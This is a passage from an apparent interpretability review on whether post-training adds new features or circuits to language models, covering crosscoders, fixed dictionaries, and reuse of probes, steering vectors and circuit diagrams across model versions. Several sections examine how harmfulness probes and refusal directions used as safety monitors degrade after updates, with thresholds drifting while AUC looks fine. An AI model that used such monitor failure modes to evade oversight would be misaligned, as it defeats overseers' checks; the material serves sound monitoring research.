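They also steered two base models towards the state changes typical of their trained versions, and tested each on problems it had failed in all eight unsteered attempts. With steering, the models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems within eight attempts. The unsteered score of zero is misleading because they selected the problems for having that score. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, and a 34% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts.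 The effect of steering is therefore unclear without a fresh set of unsteered attempts.

Even a large reorganization would not show that training built new circuits, because rerouting includes using old computations in a different order. All four trained models had also learned from written reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning alone.

### Features that only one model seems to have

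Shared dictionaries address a narrower question, which is whether training adds features. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models on the same text and rebuilds both from one list of features:

base activations ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j(base)
trained activations ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j(trained)

Here f_j is the strength of feature j on a given token. Both models share this strength, but each has its own direction d_j for the feature. If the base model's direction has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the trained model. Lindsey and colleagues found such features and suggested that training had introduced them.

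In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of these features can be artefacts of the penalty that keeps the list sparse. The original crosscoder is trained to minimize the error in rebuilding the activations plus this penalty, which is the length of each direction multiplied by the feature's strength.

The penalty can remove a feature that is only weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature at strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the trained model and 0.2 to the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. For the base model, a direction of length d costs

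(0.2 − d)² + 0.4d

This is 0.08 at the correct length of 0.2 and reaches its minimum of 0.04 at a length of zero. The crosscoder therefore sets the base model's direction to zero, which makes the feature look new, although training only made an existing feature five times stronger.

The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. Suppose a feature has length 1 in both models. One shared entry adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and separate entries for the base and trained models also add 2 in total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and the split version looks like an old feature that disappeared and a new one that replaced it.

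Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features are active and does not penalize their length. Most of its chat-only features passed, including features for a user stating false information and for several kinds of request that the model refuses.

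The surviving features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid by adding groups of these features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens they scored in an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, compared with 6% for the less specific half. But over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not rebuild accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as all the crosscoder's features did.

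A feature can pass the test without being new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that has become active in other situations. This is because both models must share one value of f_j on each token. Suppose the base model has a feature that is active on insults, and training also makes it active on the marker that opens the model's reply. On that marker the feature is active in the trained model but not in the base model, so the crosscoder may need a separate entry whose base direction is zero. Pure rerouting would then look like a new feature. This may be common, since 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

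### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a different method, called Fixed-SAE Track. They saved a model repeatedly during reinforcement learning and trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the saved versions. Each feature then has the same direction in every version, so the researchers can follow how its strength changes.

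The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through some training after pretraining. During 600 steps of reinforcement learning in mathematics, most of the change occurred in about ten of 12,288 features. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while the weakened ones responded to details of the problem and connecting text. The largest changes were in the last layers. About 86% of the total strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps.

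The reward required a correct answer inside a special tag or box, so Du and colleagues measured both strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in the required tag or box, and lenient accuracy, which requires only a correct answer. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
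| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the model's strict accuracy, and steering reproduced the whole gain. Training raised lenient accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Du and colleagues say steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but the table shows more than 100% on both measures. The steered results also come from the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest setting reduced strict accuracy to zero.

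This experiment is good evidence that the model could already mark an answer and only had to do so more often. It provides little evidence about reasoning, because the short training run hardly improved it. Formatting may also explain part of the gap that Venhoff and colleagues measured. They told the trained models to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, but gave the base and hybrid models only the question. Grading the answers with a language model probably removed most of the effect of a missing box, but not the effect of the extra instruction.

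Prompting alone can close much of such a gap. Du and colleagues report that worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly equal to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, worked examples produced only about a third of the gain that reinforcement learning did.

Longer training did improve reasoning. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and nearly every answer had a wrapper. Du and colleagues did not reproduce this later gain by steering, so the evidence that training reused existing mechanisms is weakest during the period when the model learned the most.

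### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that it got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct.

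The base model could therefore already solve these problems. It also caught up with the trained model on the AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, solving 61.6% of them to the trained model's 61.4% when both had 256 attempts per problem. But a rare success doesn't show that the base model used the same mechanism as the trained model, because it may have found the answer by another route that works less often.

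Whether a gain counts as new knowledge also depends on the number of attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) proposes counting it only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. The base model had an average chance of 78% of solving each of Du and colleagues' 29 problems within eight attempts. It would therefore be expected to fail all eight attempts on about six of them, and if it finished those attempts, the gains would count as new knowledge under this criterion. With 64 attempts, none of the gains qualifies.

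On other tasks, the starting model falls short of the trained one even when given many more attempts. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. After reinforcement learning, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found within 1,024. The strategies also worked with new variables and on one type of problem for which training had never required them. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the starting model had weak components of these strategies and that training combined them into reliable procedures. The results on the 29 school problems should therefore not be generalized to everything reinforcement learning can teach.

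### What a fixed dictionary can miss

Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Deleting them reduced its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while deleting a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model added at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model.

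Something in the trained model must keep these features active. It could be an old computation that training strengthened or a new one, and we can't tell which from a list of features. Du and colleagues' result therefore fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a feature can exist in the base model without the computation that makes it useful.

Du and colleagues' dictionary also leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so new features could be in the missing half. They trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so it may miss features that appear only during reasoning. They propose a synthetic benchmark, with target features known in advance, to test whether their method can detect new features at all, but they give no results from it. The absence of new features in their main experiment is therefore weak evidence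 that training created none.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) did report new features. It describes 13 whose scores for involvement in reasoning were close to zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and argues that training built them from scratch, because none was appreciably active at first. However, a feature can be inactive because the model seldom writes the kind of text that triggers it. Running the early model on the later model's answers would test this. If the features became active, that would show the early model already had them.

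Even a complete dictionary would not show which features drive which. Suppose feature a receives input from feature c with a virtual weight of 0.9, and training adds a connection from feature b with a weight of 0.8. On a text where b and c both have a strength of 1, a rises from 0.9 to 1.7. Increasing the weight of the old connection from 0.9 to 1.7 would have the same effect. Fixed-SAE Track would record an increase of 0.8 in feature a either way, with no new feature. Deleting b from the trained model's activations separates the two cases, because a falls to 0.9 if training added the new connection and stays at 1.7 if it strengthened the old one.

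## Whether interpretability results on a base model carry over after training

A researcher who has studied a base model may have built a feature dictionary, probes, steering vectors and circuit diagrams. Developers often release trained versions of the same model within months, and rebuilding every tool for each version takes a lot of work. Training a single dictionary can take two billion tokens of activations. A probe takes little compute to fit but needs labelled examples, and a circuit diagram takes many patching experiments. A researcher who reuses these tools on the trained model avoids that work, but assumes that training left the features and connections they describe in place.

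### What each kind of change should break

The tools should fail in different ways depending on whether training rescaled old components, joined them or added new directions.

| Change | Feature dictionary | Probe | Circuit diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Still valid | Ranks prompts correctly, but its threshold is off | Right edges, wrong strengths |
| Joining | Still valid, but features are active in new situations | May respond to new kinds of text | Lacks edges |
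| New direction | Lacks an entry | Still reads the old property, but not the new one | Lacks nodes and edges |

Suppose a probe scores prompts for harmfulness, and its scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. If training makes the feature 50% stronger, every score is multiplied by 1.5. The prompts keep the same ranking, but the threshold is now 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the probe flags about 6% of harmless prompts.

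Joining two skills leaves the dictionary intact but can make the base model's circuit diagram misleading. In the example of skills f and g, the diagram shows g taking its input from the letters of the prompt. After training connects f to g, a researcher relying on that diagram might suppress the letter features to stop g, but g would still operate on the output of f.

A new direction is harder to notice because a dictionary can often approximate it by combining old directions. The researcher then sees several familiar labels instead of a single new feature.

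### Dictionaries moved to chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained dictionaries on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models. They then replaced that layer's activations in each chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured the loss on ordinary text. For Mistral-7B's chat version, the loss rose from 1.70 nats to 1.78 with its own dictionary and to 1.80 with the base model's. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

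There were two exceptions. First, the dictionaries failed on activations with unusually large norms. These made up fewer than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of most tests. For Mistral-7B, further training the dictionary on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations fixed this problem, and the dictionary then performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Second, the base dictionary did not transfer at all in the third model, Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that transfer depends on the model and on how it was fine-tuned.

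Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested dictionaries of 65,536 features, trained on base models, on six chat models at three depths. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variation in activations by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the change in text rather than from training.

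Yet different features were active in the two models. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, Galichin and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning makes old features active in new situations, which they call feature drift. This fits joining, but the dictionary's squared error on the same tokens was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models, which is large enough that it could hide new directions.

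Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal has the same ambiguity. A model's refusal direction is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. They took the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and combined them to match this direction as closely as possible, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.51. Removing the combined direction from the model's activations disabled refusal about as well as removing the true one, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Features chosen by their activity in the base model did much worse, and only 5 of the 64 appeared in both sets.

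The old dictionary was therefore good enough to control refusal, provided the researchers chose features by their activity in the chat model. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length. The rest may lie in old features outside the 64 or in a direction the dictionary lacks.

Dictionaries seem to transfer better after reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a base model's dictionary to guide reinforcement learning, ran the same mathematics and code answers through Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training. Of the 1,000 features active most often before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder on three versions of a model at once and found many features specific to the version with supervised fine-tuning, but far fewer specific to the version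 with reinforcement learning. A dictionary for an early layer should be safer to reuse than one for a late layer, because in Du and colleagues' main experiment the largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27.

### Why a small average error proves little

Most of these results are averages over many tokens, so a rare feature hardly affects them. Suppose training adds a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 20% of the variation in the activations there. If the base dictionary misses it completely, the unexplained share of the variation rises by 0.2 / 10,000, or 0.002 percentage points. If missing the feature also adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0002 nats. The two dictionaries for Mistral-7B's chat version differed by 0.02 nats, so the base dictionary could lack a hundred such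 features, including one that controls whether the model refuses, without anyone noticing from the loss.

Some common measures also make transfer look better than it is. Researchers often report the share of the loss that a dictionary recovers, compared with setting the whole layer to zero. For Mistral-7B's chat version, zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10.37 nats. The base dictionary recovers 98.85% by this measure and the chat dictionary 99.01%, but almost any reconstruction is far better than zeros, and Kissane and colleagues call that baseline very unrealistic. The dictionaries differed much more in the share of the variation they explained, which was 60.9% for the base dictionary and 69.2% for the chat one.

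*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar mismatch for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where reusing a dictionary trained on the base model worsened the reconstruction more than it worsened the loss. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features but also adds some chat features that have little effect on predicting the next token. The number of frequent features retained is even weaker evidence about new ones, because a feature can be important without being among the 1,000 most frequent.

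*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base dictionaries for a Gemma model with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar losses, but the base dictionaries rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat versions. The base dictionaries therefore missed about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the chat versions about 4%.

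### Probes that rank well with the wrong threshold

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe questions from safe questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained as a chat model.

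The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 31° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models.

This is less surprising than it seems, because the AUC is a forgiving measure. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width whose means are d standard deviations apart, then

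AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. A rotation of 30° should multiply the separation by cos 30° ≈ 0.87, which gives d = 1.57 and an AUC of 0.87. Even a probe that lost an eighth of its separation would therefore lose only 0.03 in AUC. The probes did better than this calculation predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions they don't read.

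Other probes fared worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with low-rank updates caused a drop this large in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had also been quantized. Probes for private information had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes trained on the same set of safe and unsafe questions that Tsatsos used.

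In most of these cases, fine-tuning moved the information rather than erasing it. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, and this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its relation to a set of reference activations. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after fine-tuning for refusal, and using relative descriptions greatly reduced the loss.

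Reinforcement learning can make probes less accurate. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of 0.9998 or higher. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested probes for which of several items in the prompt belongs to a given name, as a model underwent reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, leaving accuracy at 0.792. The model may no longer represent the remaining information, or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The data needed to reproduce this result are not yet public.

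A probe's threshold may stop working after the model is updated, even if the probe still ranks prompts well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mostly replaced base models with chat models. In a second group of nine, between versions that were mostly already instruction-tuned, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in their data and prompt formats, so the kind of training may not explain the contrast.

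The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing Mistral-7B with its chat version. The AUC barely changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because scores had risen overall.

This looks much like the expected effect of rescaling. In 63 tests at various layers of the second group of models, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores on harmless prompts to match the new mean and standard deviation. The adjusted scores predicted the change in the share of these prompts flagged to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of tests. But many changes to the weights can shift a probe's scores, so the match doesn't show that training only rescaled old components.

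### Steering vectors and circuit diagrams

A direction that transfers well for reading may transfer less well for steering, because steering also depends on how later layers respond. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a linear map to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between language models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's accuracy above chance, while the transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that a linear map can also move whole dictionaries between models of different sizes. A successful map shows that two models represent similar things, but not that they use them in the same way.

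*Steering Awareness* (2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning that taught it to report when someone had added a steering vector to its activations. In each model, a linear rule (a matrix plus a constant) predicted how an added vector would affect activations later in the network. The predictions had a cosine similarity with the real effects of 0.79 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one, but the two rules' predictions pointed in different directions. Adding the effect predicted from the base model to the fine-tuned model's activations did not make it report anything, while adding the effect predicted from the fine-tuned model did.

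*Steering Awareness* concludes that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway rather than building a new one. The evidence is limited, since a new pathway could also follow a linear rule. The distinction doesn't matter for reusing results from the base model, because the base model's rule gives the wrong prediction either way.

Circuit diagrams have the weakest record of carrying over after training. As noted earlier, the overlap that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning was barely above chance. In the same paper, written for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they also tracked the base circuit during training. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, the circuit kept 63.5% of its attention heads after one pass through the data with supervised fine-tuning, and 59.0% after two. With reinforcement learning, the share rose from 69.8% to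 72.5%.

They suggest that reinforcement learning may restore parts of a circuit that earlier training disrupted. This is a natural reading because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. The overlap rose from 52% after fine-tuning to 68% after reinforcement learning, so at least 47 of the 297 original heads must have left the circuit and returned. But without a baseline from repeated searches of one unchanged model, it is unclear how much of the damage and recovery is real.

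Neither the shift in a model's output probabilities nor the importance of individual heads predicted the damage to the circuit. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of the circuit than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning, although its output probabilities had moved further from the base model's, so similar outputs don't guarantee similar circuits. The correlation between a head's importance in the base model and how much that head changed was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning, which is not statistically significant, and 0.022 for reinforcement learning.

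The training method can affect the kind of computation a model uses as well as the number of heads. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on written reasoning that justified each decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. A diagram of the refusal computation in one trained model may therefore not fit another, even if both started from the same base model.

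### Checks that do not depend on the word "new"

A researcher can decide whether to reuse a tool by testing it on the trained model, without first settling whether training built anything new.

Researchers should measure a dictionary's error on the texts that matter as well as on average. In the rare-feature example, the unexplained share rises by 0.002 percentage points over all tokens but by 20 points on the tokens where the feature is active. Researchers can also train a probe on the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If that probe predicts refusal, for example, the dictionary is missing something relevant to refusal. A direct test is to run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction and check whether it still refuses the same requests.

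A probe's AUC is not enough to show that the probe carries over after training. Shire and Kim tested an AUC-based check on cases where the share of harmless prompts flagged had doubled or halved, and it detected only 2% of them. A check using the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored harmless prompts detected 92% and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the share flagged back to within about 4% of its target on average, without any new labels.

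The most relevant test for a circuit is to run the base model's circuit alone inside each trained model, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking. A researcher also needs to switch off the old circuit in the trained model. If the model keeps the skill, it has another route that the circuit diagram doesn't show. For a steering vector, the researcher can measure its effect and side effects in the trained model.

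### Predicting where reuse will fail

These checks cover only the texts that a researcher tries, so they could all miss a connection that matters in one request out of a million. Knowing what kind of change training made would help the researcher choose what to test. If training mostly rescaled old components, the thresholds need rechecking. If it joined old features, the researcher should test texts in which those features occur together, and if it added a direction, texts that activate it.

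The kind of change also affects which repairs can work. Resetting a threshold is enough if the scores have only shifted or stretched, and a linear map is enough if the information has moved. Neither repair can identify a feature that the base model never had or recover information that the trained model no longer represents.

A sceptic can answer that simpler facts already predict most failures. Duan trained a model to predict how much each probe's AUC would fall. When the model used only basic facts, such as the probe's subject, its layer and the kind of update, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes. Adding measurements of the probe and of the original model's activations raised this to 0.70. None of these inputs describes whether the update rescaled, joined or added directions.

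But the kind of training does not always predict whether results carry over. Distillation rotated the safety direction by more than 30° and left Tsatsos's probes working, while reinforcement learning, which usually changes a model less, made Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe much worse. What the update did to the relevant features might explain such cases. None of these studies classified its updates that way, so whether such a classification predicts failures better than the training method does is untested.

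## Tests on networks and skills known in advance

Methods for detecting new circuits are hard to check on a language model, because nobody knows which of its circuits are new. If two methods disagree about the same weight update, running both on a network whose circuits the researcher already knows would show which one to trust. Du and colleagues proposed a synthetic benchmark of this kind for features, and several existing networks could be used to test circuit methods in the same way.

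### Hand-coded circuits

The best-understood test network has weights that researchers wrote by hand, following the construction for circuits that share neurons. Each small circuit has four neurons per layer and rotates its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle, but only while its switch is on. The switch is off for signals below 0.25 and fully on for signals above 0.75, which stops small amounts of noise from spreading.

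In the main test, 557 circuits shared layers of 1,000 neurons, which would have held only 250 circuits if each had needed its own neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than guessing for four of its five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three active at a time, at least one circuit failed on its first rotation.

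Once noise gets past the switch of an inactive circuit, that circuit adds noise of its own, which opens more switches. For T circuits with d neurons per layer in a network with D, avoiding this takes roughly

T d² / D² < 0.004

At a width of 1,000, the limit is 250 circuits, which is no more than would fit without sharing. At 2,000, the limit is 1,000 circuits, twice as many as would fit without sharing, and at 10,000 it is ten times as many. A small network of this kind therefore works reliably only when it has almost no superposition.

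Within the working range, a researcher can add one more circuit and know the exact change in every weight. But the network still has more than one correct list of parts. The weights that operate the switches are the same in every circuit, so the construction stores them in one shared matrix and adds each circuit's rotation separately. A decomposition method should pass whether it finds this shared part or 557 complete circuits.

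These networks are a poor guide to what training produces. They have no attention, their circuits never exchange information, and the same circuits stay active from the first layer to the last.

### Toy networks that learn to share neurons

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies a circuit learned through training. The network has 100 inputs, exactly three of which are active at a time, and 1,000 neurons. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, a final layer must output whether both are active.

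Hänni and colleagues' hand-designed solution connects each neuron to only a few inputs. The trained network connected every neuron to every input, using only two weight values per neuron. In a typical case, about three-quarters of the weights are 0.1 and the rest are −0.25, in no apparent order. For any two inputs x and y, the neurons therefore fall into four types, depending on which weight each input has. The table gives their activity with an offset of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

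| Active inputs | x: 0.1, y: 0.1 | x: 0.1, y: −0.25 | x: −0.25, y: 0.1 | x: −0.25, y: −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| y only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives x AND y. Averaging over many neurons of each type reduces the noise from other inputs. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers, and the network stayed dense even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

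Newgas notes that other combinations of the same neurons give other logical functions. For example, adding the two inner columns, subtracting the last column twice and dividing by 0.15 gives x XOR y. Suppose a base model uses such a layer only for AND, and training adds a readout for XOR. Comparing the neurons would show nothing new, but comparing how later layers respond would show a new computation. The base model already computed XOR only if a signal that no later layer reads counts as a computation.

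This toy model covers only part of the problem, because its inputs and outputs don't share dimensions. The circuit also needs sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training became more likely to produce cruder solutions.

Another toy network led to a dispute over whether it computed in superposition at all. APD's developers built it to test their method. It has 50 neurons and must apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that inputs were sharing neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training target, and found that the advantage vanished without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these results come from single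 runs and leave the full mechanism unexplained.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either ignore half its inputs, with an error of 1 on each and no error on the rest, or handle all of them with an error of 0.8 on each. Training on squared error favors ignoring half, because the average is 0.5, compared with 0.64 for handling all of them. With the fourth power, the average is still 0.5 for ignoring half but falls to 0.41 for handling all of them, so training favors the second option.

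With the fourth power, their network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates its own group of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one input's activity onto another's codeword, the network's largest output always switched to the second input. Given the codewords, a three-number description of the network has a loss within 13% of the trained network's. The network that ignores half its inputs has 28 times the trained network's loss.

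Codewords that the researchers designed worked just as well in this three-number description. Two training runs could therefore assign different neurons to an input while building the same mechanism, and a reliable test for newness should not count that as a difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test decomposition methods, but it has only one layer and never combines two inputs. It is also unclear how closely language models resemble it. However, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites evidence from the same two researchers that large language models correct errors in individual features, as Hänni and colleagues' deeper constructions must.

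### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI models that use attention and learn from real text, in this case Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages superposition.

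For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a quoted string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

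Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. A very long list should dilute this average and lead the model to use too few closing brackets. The complete model does make this mistake on long nested lists.

In a weight-sparse model, the connection from skill f to skill g can be exactly zero before further training and nonzero afterwards, so a new edge can be identified without a cut-off. A circuit comparison that gives the wrong answer here can't be trusted on a dense model, but a correct answer would not refute the sceptic, because sparsity removes most of the superposition the sceptic's argument depends on.

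The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and mapped the change across, the dense model favoured the other mark. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

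| Test bed | Can stand in for | Cannot stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded rotation circuits | A known circuit added to others in the same neurons | What training produces, or circuits that feed each other |
| Newgas's AND network | Trained computations spread over every neuron | Inputs that share dimensions, or many layers |
| 50-neuron ReLU network | Trained circuits with overlapping groups of neurons | Computations that combine features, or many layers |
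| Weight-sparse transformers | Attention, several layers and real text | Heavy superposition |

### Composed skills in language models

None of these test beds shows what happens when a model learns to combine two skills. The string experiment by Yuan and colleagues is the best starting point for studying this, because they controlled which skills the model had before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs, compared with 15% after fine-tuning on correct answers.

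A unit built for one particular pair of functions could not produce this result, because the test pairs never appeared in that training. The ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown and had practised composition only on strings solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with about 17% without the string practice. Reinforcement learning must therefore have added something fairly general.

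On three-function problems, the model at first ignored the composition in more than half of its answers and often misread the nesting in the rest. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. This change in errors suggests that the model could have learned a better way to read nested requests and work through them in writing, with the circuits for the functions themselves unchanged.

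Yuan and colleagues also compared the models when each had many attempts at a problem. The earlier model could already solve many two-function problems under these conditions, so some route between the functions probably existed. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The researchers take this as clear evidence of a new skill.

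But strengthening an old skill can also produce a lead that grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a model gets each of five steps right 20% of the time, and training raises this to 60%. Its chance of solving the whole problem in one attempt rises from 0.03% to 7.8%, a gain of less than 8 points. With 1,024 attempts, it succeeds at least once about 28% of the time before training and almost always after, a gap of about 72 points.

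Later studies of composition have mostly measured behaviour too. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used similar string tasks and distinguished skills from routing mechanisms, which determine where each skill gets its input. When they left a skill or a routing mechanism out of reinforcement learning, the model had to practise it in combination with others to repair the gap, because practising it alone was not enough. If a route has to be learned in this way, a model that only reroutes old skills may still have gained something new.

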